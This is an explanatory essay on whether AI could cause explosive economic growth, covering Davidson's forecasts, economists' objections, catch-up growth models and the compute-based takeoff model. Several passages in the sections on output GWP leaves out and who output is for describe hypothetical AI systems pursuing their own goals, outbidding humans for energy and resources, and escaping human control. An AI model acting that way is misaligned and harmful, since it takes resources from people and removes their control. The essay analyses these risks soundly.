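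Vollrath also doubted that AI could do much to improve some services, such as a massage, a restaurant meal or an exercise class. Customers might not always want an improvement. He did not want dinner at a nice restaurant with his wife to be more efficient, for example. He guessed that as AI made other things cheap, more people would make goods by hand and sell them because the methods were inefficient. He called this pure speculation, though he thought he could already see hints of it.

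If his argument is right, growth would slow but could still be fast. In the example with an elasticity of ½, output still rises about sevenfold in ten years. The starting shares also matter a great deal. If B accounted for only 10% of spending at first, total growth would begin at 46% and take 14 years to fall to 30%. Vollrath himself mentioned ways in which growth could stay high. If AI improved every product by at least 20% a year, growth would not fall below 20%. AI might also invent new kinds of products, which would attract spending and keep output growing quickly for a while.

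Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy had already considered people who want carers, athletes or priests to be human for its own sake. He doubted that this preference alone would prevent explosive growth, because not everybody shares it. A single group without it could grow explosively and eventually raise world growth. Suppose such a group produced 1% of world output and grew by 50% a year while everyone else grew by 2%. If the prices of its products held up, the group would produce more than half of world output after 12 years, and after 13 years world output would be growing by more than 30% a year.

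That answers an objection about what the average person wants, but the group would still need some use for all its output. Davidson also argued in the Open Philanthropy report that individuals can get used to their wealth rising by 30% a year and still want more. This is weaker evidence, because individuals who get rich can hire other people to serve them, which a whole population can't do.

### Jeff Bezos's refrigerators

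In his emails to Vollrath, Davidson pointed out how far most people are from having everything they want. The world's average income is about a sixth of the American average, so bringing everyone up to the American level would multiply GWP by six. Some people already have incomes 10 to 1,000 times the American average, and bringing everyone up to their level would multiply GWP by 60 to 6,000. At 30% annual growth, a sixfold increase would take 7 years, a 60-fold increase 16 years, and a 6,000-fold increase 33 years.

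Vollrath thought world poverty was a good counter-argument to his point about demand. Even if he was right, the effect might be small while billions of people were still acquiring the housing and durable goods of a rich country. He added that 30% growth would soon make everyone rich enough for demand to matter. Davidson's figures support both points, since a sixfold increase would take only seven years of explosive growth. How quickly poor countries could adopt the technology is a separate question.

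The comparison with rich people did not persuade Vollrath. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had roughly 60,000 times Vollrath's wealth but did not own 60,000 times as many refrigerators. Vollrath thought Bezos invested most of his income, and that much of what he did buy took a lot of labour to produce. His example was a tailored suit made from yarn that Peruvian villagers had spun by hand, which might be very comfortable but would be very bad for labour productivity.

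Vollrath also wrote that Bezos's investments are not part of GDP. That is true when an investor buys existing shares, but GDP includes the warehouses and machines that companies build with investors' money. Output could therefore keep growing after the rich had bought all they wanted, as long as they expected new factories and robots to pay off. But if nobody wanted much more of what the factories made, they would need some reason to expect that.

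Davidson was still puzzled. If everyone bought what Bezos buys, and prices stayed the same, average consumption would surely rise by the full 10,000 times that he had assumed for the sake of argument. Vollrath answered with an imaginary group of 100 people. Ninety-nine of them consume one unit of goods each, and each unit takes one unit of inputs to make. The hundredth is Bezos, who consumes 10,000 units that take two units of inputs each. Vollrath then supposed that everybody lived like Bezos:

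| | Goods | Inputs | Goods per unit of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 ordinary people and one Bezos | 10,099 | 20,099 | 0.502 |
| 100 people living like Bezos | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.500 |

Productivity falls slightly, even though people consume 99 times as much. Vollrath conceded that the second row was better for raw consumption, but he doubted that anyone would want to use two million units of inputs to give everybody a llama-hair suit.

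Davidson had the better argument on this point, because his forecast was about output, and output rises enormously in the example. Whether productivity falls at all depends on how output is measured. Statisticians weight goods by price, and a suit that takes twice the inputs would normally cost about twice as much. If each of Bezos's units counts as two, productivity is the same in both rows.

The example leaves out where the extra inputs come from. Living like Bezos takes about 100 times as many inputs as the group used before. Robots could supply them if people only wanted good suits, but if they wanted handmade suits, people would have to spin the yarn by hand. Hand-spinners would become extremely expensive, so prices would change, contrary to Davidson's assumption. Vollrath's objection therefore applies best to goods that people value because a human made them. Other luxuries are expensive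 today mostly because nobody has yet found a cheaper way to make them.

By the end of the exchange, Vollrath was sure that productivity would eventually reach a maximum, because people would keep moving their spending towards things that are hard to improve. But he did not know whether the maximum was 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 times today's level, and he could imagine it being 100 or 1,000 times and decades or centuries away. At 30% a year, it would take at least 18 years or so to reach 100 times today's level and 26 to reach 1,000 times, and longer if growth slowed on the way, as it would. Davidson counted any period of more than ten years at 30% as explosive growth, and ten years would multiply output by 14. A maximum of 10 times today's level would be too low for that if output depended on productivity alone, but 100 times would be more than enough.

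### Defence and health

Davidson found two kinds of spending that might not shrink as machines improved. The first was military spending. Countries compete for power, so a government whose rivals are arming quickly may spend more, even if AI makes weapons much cheaper to produce. Without that competition, cheaper weapons would take a smaller share of income if goods were complements. The second was spending on control of resources. In his report for Open Philanthropy, he thought it unlikely that everyone would let this spending fall towards zero, because that would mean giving up their influence over others.

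Vollrath agreed, writing that when people buy much more of whatever becomes cheap, the fast-improving product eventually dominates the economy, and total growth rises towards the rate of the fastest-growing product instead of the slowest. The last column of the table above shows this case. If countries kept military spending at a fixed share of income, the result would be closer to the column for an elasticity of 1, where growth doesn't slow down. That share would have to be large to produce explosive growth, because military production growing by 50% a year would add only 2.5 percentage points to total growth if it accounted for 5% of spending. An arms race that took up most of the economy could still produce explosive growth, though people might be no better off.

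The other exception was health. Davidson described robots that could mine raw materials and build factories to make more robots, with no human help. They could not provide some things, such as haircuts, massages or priests, and in other roles, such as butlers, extra robots would just get in the way. People might stop once they had made enough robots to meet their immediate needs, or they might build an enormous number to do medical research, because people will pay a great deal for better health.

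Vollrath thought this was the right way to think about demand. "I always want more health," he wrote, "but I won't always want more butlers." He expected that people would probably always want to be healthier, even by minuscule amounts, and might want it more as they grew richer, since a comfortable life is worth prolonging. To improve their health, he could see people continuing to produce robots or letting the robots reproduce without end.

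This was Vollrath's most important concession, because it gives people a reason to keep building machines after they have enough consumer goods. Building them would also raise measured output directly, since GWP includes new capital goods. But longer lives do not in themselves count towards GWP, and some medical research has to wait for trial results. Research would therefore keep output growing fast only if people kept adding robots to it, and they might stop if more robots no longer produced better treatments.

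### How much can one person consume?

Gaggl tried to estimate when people would have as much as they could consume. He assumed that machines did all the work, that people still owned everything the machines made, and that the only reason to produce more was for people to consume it. Because people have limited time and space in which to consume, he looked to the very rich for an upper limit. He took the rise in Bill Gates's net worth between 2017 and 2018, about $4 billion, as a rough maximum for what one person could consume in a year.

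He put average output per person at about $23,000. To reach $4 billion, it would have to grow about 174,000-fold. The time this takes is

ln(174,000) ÷ ln(1.30) ≈ 46 years

At 2% growth it would take about 600 years. A larger population makes little difference. Gaggl found that at 30% growth it would still take less than 50 years if the population doubled to 15 billion, and about 56 years if the population reached 100 billion.

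An increase in net worth is an odd measure of consumption, because it is money that Gates did not spend. Hardly anyone consumes $4 billion worth of goods in a year. But the calculation doesn't depend much on the limit, because growth at 30% is so fast:

| Most that one person can consume in a year | Years to reach it at 30% growth | Years to reach it at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | 46 | 609 |
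| $40 million | 28 | 377 |
| $4 million | 20 | 260 |
| $400,000 | 11 | 144 |

Even a limit of $400,000 a year would leave room for a decade of explosive growth. Gaggl, using his own figure, similarly thought explosive growth was conceivable for a few decades, but he saw the limit as another reason to distrust projections in which growth keeps accelerating for much longer.

Davidson liked the calculation but thought growth might last longer than it suggested, because people could keep doing research to get more from the same physical resources. Gaggl agreed, assuming that more consumption is always better. But if people had all they could use, they might want more variety instead, and innovation could then continue without raising GWP per person. Happiness might keep growing after output had stopped growing.

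Vollrath and Gaggl differ slightly on the effect of new kinds of products. Vollrath expected them to attract spending and so keep output growing, while Gaggl thought variety might make people happier without adding to GWP. Who is right depends partly on how statisticians value a product that did not exist the year before.

Gaggl was interested in steering innovation towards machines that help workers because he worried that companies' desire to cut labour costs can lead to inequality and unrest. But if replacing all workers could bring the whole world to maximum consumption within a few decades, he thought governments might do better to let it happen and redistribute income in the meantime. He stressed that this depended heavily on being confident that the world would reach that point.

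Vollrath's calculation uses averages, but the result could change depending on who owns the machines. Poor people have many unmet wants, but they can buy more only if some of the new income reaches them. If a few people owned nearly all the machines, those few might run out of things to buy while everyone else still had too little. His concession about world poverty therefore assumes that some of the gains reach poor people.

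Concentrated ownership could reduce output in another way. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (2024) presents a simple model with uncompetitive product and labour markets, in which more productive automation lowers GDP if the economy has a certain structure. Models with competitive markets give the opposite result, so this is a warning about market power, not a general reason to expect better machines to lower output.

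### Output that GWP leaves out

In response to Davidson's draft, Korinek first asked what exactly was supposed to grow. GWP counts final goods, which include the things people consume and the capital goods, such as machines and server farms, that help produce them. It leaves out intermediate goods, which businesses use up in production, because their value is already included in that of the final product.

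Suppose a power company sells $100 of electricity to a business that runs an AI system. If the business uses it to give a household $120 worth of tutoring, GDP includes the $120 but not the electricity sale. If the AI system instead uses the electricity for its own purposes and the business sells nothing, the power company's $100 of output and the business's $100 of costs cancel out, adding nothing to GDP. If a family would otherwise have used that electricity for heating, GDP is $100 lower than it would have been.

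Korinek thought that AI could take off while the human economy stood relatively still, because most of what an AI system needs to keep running, such as energy and maintenance, counts as intermediate goods. Real human GDP might even decline if AI systems drove up the price of scarce resources that people also need. He considered this one of the central scenarios.

He explained it with two trading islands, one inhabited by humans and the other by AIs. The humans sell simple goods such as oil, and their technology hardly changes, while the AIs sell amazing services, and their technology doubles every year. The humans enjoy the services, but these make up only a small part of what they buy, and each year they have to pay more for their own energy.

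Some simple numbers show how far apart the islands can drift. Suppose AI services take 3% of human spending and the humans get twice as much from them every year, which adds 3 percentage points to human growth. Energy takes 10% of spending, and higher prices make the humans use 10% less of it each year, which subtracts one point. Nothing else changes, so human GDP grows by 2% a year. If both islands start with an output of 100 and spending shares stay the same, the result is:

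| Year | Human GDP | AI GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 102 | 200 |
| 5 | 110 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 122 | 102,400 |

The growth rate of the islands' combined output would be 51% in the first year and almost 100% by the tenth, but a statistician on the human island would report 2% throughout.

The result depends on the humans spending so little on AI services. If AI services took 30% of their spending, human GDP would grow by 29% a year. Korinek therefore assumes, much as Vollrath does, that people keep spending most of their money on things AI does not improve. Korinek's example differs in having a second island, where others keep buying what AI produces.

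Investment is a harder problem for his scenario. Real server farms stand in ordinary countries, and GDP includes the cost of building them, as Korinek acknowledged. If AI systems needed twice as many chips and power stations every year, building them would soon make up a large part of measured output. Human GDP could stagnate during a take-off only if AI improved mainly through better software, or if building for AI took resources away from other production. Statisticians might also decide not to count what AI systems build for themselves as investment, but nobody has had to make that choice yet.

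Korinek had developed the idea in his earlier work on economies of humans and machines. He told the Darden School of Business, where he taught, that economists should drop their human-centred perspective and describe people and AI systems in parallel, as two kinds of agents that absorb resources and contribute to the economy. He saw the same economic function in people consuming food and machines absorbing electricity. He regarded technology companies such as Google and Facebook as the most tangible examples so far. According to Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, he estimated that the machine economy had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade while the human economy had almost stagnated.

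The estimate is weak evidence for a hidden take-off, because GDP already includes what those companies sell to the public and what they spend on data centres. The estimate shows that one part of the economy can grow much faster than the rest, which is also possible in Vollrath's two-product example.

### Who the output is for

Davidson did not respond to this objection in his notes on Korinek's review. In the glossary of the Open Philanthropy report, he defined GWP more loosely than Korinek did, as everything the world produces, weighted by price, without requiring that people be the final users. By that definition, whatever the AIs made for each other might also count if it had a price.

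Davidson briefly distinguished human from AI output. He considered objections based on limits to how fast "a human economy" could grow, such as the time people need to adjust to new technology. He also told Gaggl that the consumption of someone like Bill Gates was useful for working out how long 30% growth could last for a human population. An economy that produced mainly for AI systems might not have these limits, since the systems could adapt faster and their demand would not level off at the same point as people's. But Davidson did not measure growth separately for the two kinds of output, and his 30% threshold applies to a single total.

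For Open Philanthropy, this gap matters more than the arguments about hours and refrigerators. Cotra had defined transformative AI by its effect on GWP, so Davidson could treat steady growth of 3% as ruling it out. Korinek warned that this left out an important and perhaps likely possibility, that AI might transform the world without much increase in human-centred GWP, or even while human living standards fell. In a loose historical parallel, European states had conquered much of the Americas by 1700, when world output was still growing by well under 1% a year.

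Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz had described how living standards might fall. In one scenario, the richest people use technology to make themselves far more intelligent than everyone else. In another, superintelligent machines separate from humanity. In both, according to the Darden School of Business article, the more productive group gains control of a growing share of scarce resources, until most people can no longer afford what they need to survive. In the two-island example, the humans would lose more from the AIs' demand for energy and land than they gained from the AIs' services.

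Gaggl raised the same concern when he asked what justified his own calculation's assumption that people would remain in charge. If AI produced the ideas that drove growth, it might eventually ignore what people wanted and look for ideas that served its own goals, which might not include economic growth. He described Korinek's work on this question as very interesting.

It may already be less clear than it seems whether people control their machines. In the conference slides *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), Korinek imagined an observer from another galaxy who sees people constantly checking the little black boxes they carry and can't tell whether the people control the boxes or the boxes control the people.

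Control also affects the argument about demand. When Vollrath asks about robot servants, he assumes that a family owns the robots and can decide it has enough. AI systems with their own goals might never have enough, and would then have no reason to stop building. Output could keep growing long after people had stopped wanting more, but much less of it would be for them.

Slow GWP growth could therefore mean that people have chosen shorter hours and handmade goods, or that AI systems are outbidding them for electricity. To distinguish the two, economists would have to look at how much households consume, what they pay for energy, and whether people who work less do so by choice.

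## How fast economies adopt new technology

A machine that can do a job adds nothing to output until somebody builds it, installs it and gets permission to use it. Benjamin Jones thought these steps would take too long to allow growth of 30% a year. Such growth would require inventors to improve technology very quickly and everyone else to rebuild the economy around each improvement.

### Rebuilding the capital stock

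At 30% growth, productivity doubles about every two and a half years, and Jones argued that gains of that size almost certainly require new equipment. After the change from horses to aeroplanes, the world had airports, supply chains and trained pilots, but few stables or coach drivers. An even bigger change might be to underground trains that cross the United States in a minute. Even if engineers could design them, people would still have to dig the tunnels, and many aeroplanes, businesses and workers would no longer be needed.

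Fast growth does not strictly require people to scrap old capital, because they can outbuild it. If the capital stock grows by 30% a year, everything that exists today makes up 27% of it after five years and 7% after ten, even if nothing wears out. The harder problem is paying for the new capital. If capital and output grow at the same rate, people have to invest

share of output = (growth rate + depreciation) × (capital ÷ annual output)

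With depreciation of 5% a year, that gives:

| Growth rate | Capital worth 3 years' output | 2 years' output | 1 year's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 24% | 16% | 8% |
| 18% | 69% | 46% | 23% |
| 30% | 105% | 70% | 35% |

Rich countries have capital, including homes, worth roughly three years' output. At that ratio, 30% growth is impossible because people would have to invest more than they produce. An economy could grow that fast only if it got far more output from each dollar of capital than economies do today.

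Whether an automated economy could manage this is partly a question about supply chains. Steelmakers need ore and electricity, machine builders need steel, and mines need machines. In 2026 an analyst building on a project that Holden Karnofsky had started combined American data on what 398 industries buy from one another with estimates of how much equipment each one needs and how fast it wears out. The analyst supposed that robots and AI did all the work and that technology otherwise stayed the same. If people reinvest all output, one particular mix of industries lets every industry expand at the same rate, and no other mix can sustain faster growth. The economy would then double in the following times:

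| | Factories run as in a national emergency | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| People reinvest everything | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| People also consume | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

All four doubling times are shorter than the 2.6 years an economy takes to double at 30% annual growth. They allow for robots at $30,000 each, computing, more expensive mining, and average delays of six months for buildings. If robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories keep today's hours, the economy still doubles in a little over two years, but this excludes consumption, mining and delays. Consumption alone would probably bring growth in that case below 30%.

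The imagined economy produces much more machinery and metal than America's and far fewer services, and the analyst found that the shift would take several years. Building four times today's capital stock with today's methods would also largely exhaust oil reserves, and 30% annual growth would reach that level in just over five years. Solar and nuclear power could replace oil and gas, but they need more capital, which slows growth. One reader also suspected that chip factories, which are complex and slow to build, would delay the rest of the expansion, which the analyst had not studied in detail.

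The calculation answers the physical half of Jones's objection well, provided that robots can do all the work. But it only covers building more factories of the kind that already exist, so it doesn't address his point about faster trains. The analyst also inferred that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen. That goes too far, because people might be able to automate everything and still forbid it, or run out of things they want to buy.

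### Resistance

Jones expected aeroplane owners and pilots to fight anything that made their planes or skills worthless. He expected doctors and lawyers to resist too, and he doubted that governments would soon replace nearly all their own staff, who often belong to powerful unions. Governments already struggle to deal with displaced workers at ordinary growth rates.

The most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues suggests how many people might object. In this scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows 15% a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income has fallen from 60% to 45%. This disruption comes at half the growth rate Davidson had in mind, and it affects people who are educated and often well organised.

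Davidson replied that the AI experts he had imagined, in fields such as medicine and law, would need little new infrastructure. Where the law required a qualified professional, AI could do most of the work and the professional could approve it. Clients who used AI would do well, and others would copy them.

Jones answered that professionals would block the technology if it replaced them, and would become the bottleneck if it still needed them. For example, if doctors had to approve an AI's work, and checking it took a tenth of the time the work itself used to take, each doctor could handle ten times as many cases. That would be an enormous improvement, but the number of doctors would still limit how many cases could be handled.

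Davidson accepted that politics could delay growth significantly, but he didn't think it could prevent it for good. If a single region allowed AI and robots to automate its economy, either other regions would follow or that region would come to dominate world output. How long this takes depends on the region's size. Suppose it grows by 30% a year and the rest of the world by 3%:

| Region's share of world output at the start | Years until it produces half |
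|---|---|
| 25% | 5 |
| 5% | 13 |
| 1% | 20 |

World growth would by then be about 16.5% a year and still rising. A small region would have trouble following this path alone, because it would have to buy chips, machines and minerals from countries that might refuse to sell. A large region could more plausibly do it. In Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), the grantmaker Rafael Latham-Proença expected competition between the United States, China and Europe to keep regulation weak. If rich democracies did regulate AI heavily, he thought the Gulf states or Russia would be better placed to automate than truly poor countries.

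Other writers doubt that competition will speed up adoption that much. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. They point out that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm. Two of the three had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

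Kapoor and colleagues do not regard such delays as fixed, and ask whether regulators could approve drugs faster or computer simulations could replace some of the testing. Their essay announces a research organisation and doesn't estimate how much the delays would reduce growth. Its examples also come from fields where mistakes can kill or ruin people. A company that uses robots to build more robots might face fewer rules at first, though complaints from neighbours could lead to more.

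The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas take a similar view in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They accept that AI's abilities are exploding and that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth as a result, but they argue that several assumptions have to hold at once, starting with fast automation across the whole economy. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% is more reasonable, which would already double incomes in about 15 years. They have also bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

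They explicitly leave the economy of 2080 or 2100 out of their argument, while Davidson's forecast runs to 2100. Even a 30-year delay would leave decades for explosive growth before then. Slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt forecasts for the 2030s, but it can rule out his forecast only if resistance lasts for generations or permanently limits what machines may do. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* simulated an economy with added frictions, such as the cost of changing jobs, and growth still exploded near full automation.

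### Catching up with today's rich

Davidson also proposed a route to explosive growth that would need no new inventions, using the comparison with today's rich from his emails to Vollrath. If AI let everybody consume $1 million of goods and services a year, as some people already do, output per person would rise a hundredfold from about $10,000. At 30% growth a year, that would take about 18 years.

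He thought this would need little new infrastructure. That is hard to believe, because the factories, houses and power stations needed to supply eight billion people with these existing goods have not been built.

Jones had a different objection. He had taken the report to be about growth in the United States and other leading economies, like most research on AI and growth, and he saw raising poor countries to existing income levels as a question for development economics. Average income in the United States is around 100 times that of the very poorest countries, and most countries do not use the technology that already exists. Economists usually blame weak property rights, unreliable contracts, corruption, political instability and civil conflict, and Jones had seen no argument that AI would solve these problems. He granted that if it did, faster growth would be more achievable. He made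 the same point about inequality within rich countries, where poverty persists despite advanced technology.

Catch-up growth could supply only part of Davidson's hundredfold rise. Bringing the whole world up to the American average would account for only the first seven of the 18 years. The other eleven would require frontier growth, because everyone would have to become much richer than the average American is now.

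Davidson replied that poor countries also lack skills, which AI could supply directly. He believed that results on cognitive tests explain much of the difference in income between countries. Skilled people who move from rich countries to poor ones typically earn nearly as much as they would at home, which suggested to him that more skilled labour would raise incomes considerably.

The salaries are weaker evidence than they look. Skilled migrants to poor countries may be well paid because they are scarce, and many work for foreign companies or aid agencies that bring their own capital and management. People who move the other way often earn several times as much with the same skills, which suggests that where people work matters a great deal.

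Davidson would have to show that abundant skill raises output even where courts are unreliable and the power often fails, while Jones would have to show that cheap expertise is mostly wasted there. A country with weak institutions whose firms adopted AI widely would be a good test. If their productivity approached that of firms in rich countries, Davidson would be right that a lack of skill had held them back.

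The evidence so far gives some support to both. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, cheap AI tools that work by text message or on basic phones can bring scarce expertise to millions of people, and already help with medical screening, weather forecasts for farmers and lesson planning. But the Bank warns that importing the tools is not enough. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that poor electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions hold back adoption. In *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, Daniel Björkegren argues that extra intelligence is worth less in poorer countries because they have fewer knowledge workers, fewer digital records and less of what AI needs to be useful.

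Some obstacles have little to do with skill. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* describes a school of development economics that blames poverty on rulers who benefit from bad government. These rulers may already know which policies would make their country richer, so better advice would change little.

### A model of delayed catch-up

In 1800, income per person in Britain was about five times that in Mali, and today it is about 25 times as high. The gap widened because the industrial revolution reached Mali much later. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, released a model of how AI might repeat this pattern.

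Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, starts from the choice a firm makes between a machine and a worker. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It is worth having in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. If the cost of robots halves every three years, they become worthwhile in Lilongwe about 15 years after they do in Seattle. In general,

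lag = halving time × log₂(the poorer country's cost disadvantage)

Comparing wages alone exaggerates the disadvantage, because workers in poor countries also tend to produce less. But high interest rates, unreliable power and a shortage of engineers make machines more expensive there. Latham-Proença settled on a lag of ten years, which corresponds to a tenfold disadvantage.

He also checked the figure against history. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries, and in their data, slow adopters were six to eight years behind fast ones for the internet, personal computers and mobile phones. He added a few years because countries that have a technology may still use it little, and this gap has widened over time.

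In the central scenario, machines take over all human tasks in the leading economies within 15 years, and growth there rises from 2% to 18% a year. The 18% comes from a 2024 model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which people invest 56% of output and two dollars of capital produce one dollar of output a year. Poorer countries get the same boost of 16 percentage points, ten years later. Being ten years late eventually costs them ten years of the full boost:

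income without the lag ÷ income with it = e^(0.16 × 10) ≈ 5

The result depends on how much machines take over and how long the lag is:

| Share of human tasks that machines take over | Growth in leading economies afterwards | Income ratio, 5-year lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 75% | 12.1% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 18% | 2.2 | 5 | 25 |

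These ratios compare a poor country's income with and without the lag, so a ratio of five does not mean that the country gets poorer. In the central scenario, average income in low- and middle-income countries outside China starts at $4,200. It reaches about $22,000 after 25 years with the lag and about $108,000 without it, according to the model's equations. Coefficient Giving valued each year of faster adoption at $42.6 trillion in today's money, more than a third of the world's current annual output.

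Jones had doubted something close to the assumption that poor countries eventually get the whole boost. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies such as electricity. Countries that did catch up often began with low-wage exports, and AI might automate that work. Latham-Proença listed permanent differences in institutions as a limitation of the model, and conceded in the blog post that full catch-up was probably too optimistic. He also considered Davidson's argument about skills, with the example of a Nigerian chemical plant that lacks engineers. He thought AI might well make up for missing skills, but would not remove the high cost of machines or the low wages that make them unattractive.

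In a sequel, *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, Proenca (2026) advised poor countries to help their firms acquire AI-driven machines. He expected this to be difficult because exporting would become harder and capital would flow towards richer countries.

The lag affects the people living with it far more than it affects GWP growth. The lagging countries have 5.4 billion people but produce about a fifth of world output. When growth in the leading economies reaches 18% in the central scenario, world growth is about 17% with the lag and 18% without it. Davidson's forecast therefore doesn't depend on poor countries catching up quickly, but it does require faster growth in the leading economies than in this model, because world growth stays well below 30% even with every task automated and no lag.

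## The compute-based model of AI takeoff

Latham-Proença assumed that machines would take over all human tasks in the leading economies within 15 years. In a 2023 report, Davidson tried to calculate a similar period, which begins when AI could readily take over a fifth of cognitive tasks and ends when it could take over every one. Cognitive tasks include the mental side of manual jobs, such as a plumber's decisions about how to fix a leak. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them.

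The calculation concerns what AI could do, not how much people use it. The full text, *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson 2023), distinguishes this from the speed at which AI changes the economy, which Davidson thought was probably more important but harder to forecast.

### Four orders of magnitude

In the model, AI becomes more capable when developers train it with more effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. For the largest training run at any time,

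effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute rises 1,000-fold, or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), if algorithms become ten times as efficient, a dollar buys four times as many calculations, and a developer spends 25 times as much. Because these three quantities are multiplied together, their growth in orders of magnitude can be added.

Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. The length of takeoff is then a distance, four orders of magnitude, divided by a speed. He first estimated the speed without any help from AI, supposing that companies and governments had "woken up" to its potential and were investing heavily:

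| Source of growth | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 2.2 years | 0.14 |
| Computation per dollar | 3 years at first, then faster | 0.10, then more |
| World spending on AI computation | 3 years | 0.10 |

These add up to about a third of an order of magnitude a year at first. Davidson used 0.4, as hardware progress would speed up. Developers could also put a larger share of the world's AI chips into a single training run. In his simple sum, that covers one of the four orders before the share reaches its limit, which leaves three for everything else:

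3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5, or about 8 years

The average speed across all four orders of magnitude is about 0.5 orders a year. Takeoff would therefore last roughly 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years if people used the new AI only for demonstrations.

### How AI shortens its own takeoff

Davidson then let AI do part of the work of improving AI. He modeled research with the semi-endogenous idea equation, which he fitted separately to chips and to algorithms. Each doubling of cumulative research spending had come with about five doublings of computation per dollar, but only about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. He called the spending estimate behind the software figure shaky.

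For automation he used the same kind of task equation as in his argument with Benjamin Jones. Its effect on research depends on how many tasks AI takes over and how much computation people give it:

| Share of research tasks automated | Research output if AI only keeps pace with people | Research output with unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
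| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

In the middle column, the gain comes from people moving to the tasks AI can't yet do. Both columns rise slowly at first and then steeply, so most of the acceleration comes late in the takeoff.

Automation also feeds back through investment. It raises world output, a richer world buys more chips and pays for larger training runs, and those runs automate more tasks. With all this included, the estimates changed as follows:

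| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple sum, no help from AI | 8 years |
| Full model, no help from AI | 12 years |
| Full model, with help from AI | 5 years |
| Median of the simulations | 3 years |

The usual summary mentions only the drop from eight years to five, leaving out the second row. Modeling human investment more carefully lengthened takeoff by half, and adding AI's contribution then shortened it by more than half.

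The last step, from five years to three, comes from the 10,000 simulations in which Davidson varied the parameters. He threw out combinations implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This tended to exclude combinations of a very wide gap and easy training, so it lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and shortened the result by about a year. Allowing for the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work shortened it by about another year.

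In his final estimate, Davidson kept the simulations' median of three years but widened the range, giving a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than about four months and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 20 years. The short end allows for a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and the long end for delays in building and using AI that the model leaves out.

The model also projects world output. Five years before full automation, output in the median simulation is doubling every 8.4 years. Three years later, it is doubling every 2.4 years, or growing by about 33% a year, so growth becomes explosive while people still do some cognitive tasks. Davidson warned that these growth rates are too high because the model has no delay between developing AI and deploying it.

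Davidson expected software to improve even faster after full automation because of the 1.25 return on software research. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Doubling the efficiency of software then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. Progress speeds up if that extra research produces more than one further doubling, and slows down if it produces less. With a return of 1.25 and no loss from researchers working in parallel, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first took a month, which was Davidson's upper estimate, the whole series would take about eight months.

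Real software would reach some limit first. A return of 0.8 would instead make each doubling take 19% longer than the one before, and the historical estimate is too uncertain to rule out a return that low. Davidson thought acceleration was more likely than not, but he acknowledged that slow computational experiments or months-long training runs could hold it back.

### Which parts come from growth economics

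The equations for research and automation are standard in growth economics, though Davidson applied them to a single industry. Economists had already used the research equation for computer chips. Davidson also limited what AI could do without more machines. He guessed that unlimited AI with no additional physical capital would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. The full report gives a fourfold increase for GDP, and he called the summary's estimate a "wild guess".

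Economics offers much less evidence about the size of the gap, which Davidson estimated from machine learning and biology. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 300 times as much computation as training its predecessor, GPT-2. He guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would require about 90,000 times as much computation (300 × 300), or about five orders of magnitude. His estimate from brain size was smaller. A 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 more IQ points. By what he called heroic extrapolation, a tenfold increase would add about 120 points, so one or two orders of magnitude would be enough to cross the gap. If AI could learn the easier tasks from examples lasting seconds but needed examples lasting months for the harder ones, the gap would exceed five orders of magnitude. He settled on four and considered anything from one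 to eight plausible.

The total training requirement also comes from outside economics. Davidson took his median of 10^36 calculations, using 2020 algorithms, from Ajeya Cotra's work, which used biology as a guide to how much computation AI would need. When he lowered the median to about 10^31, takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034.

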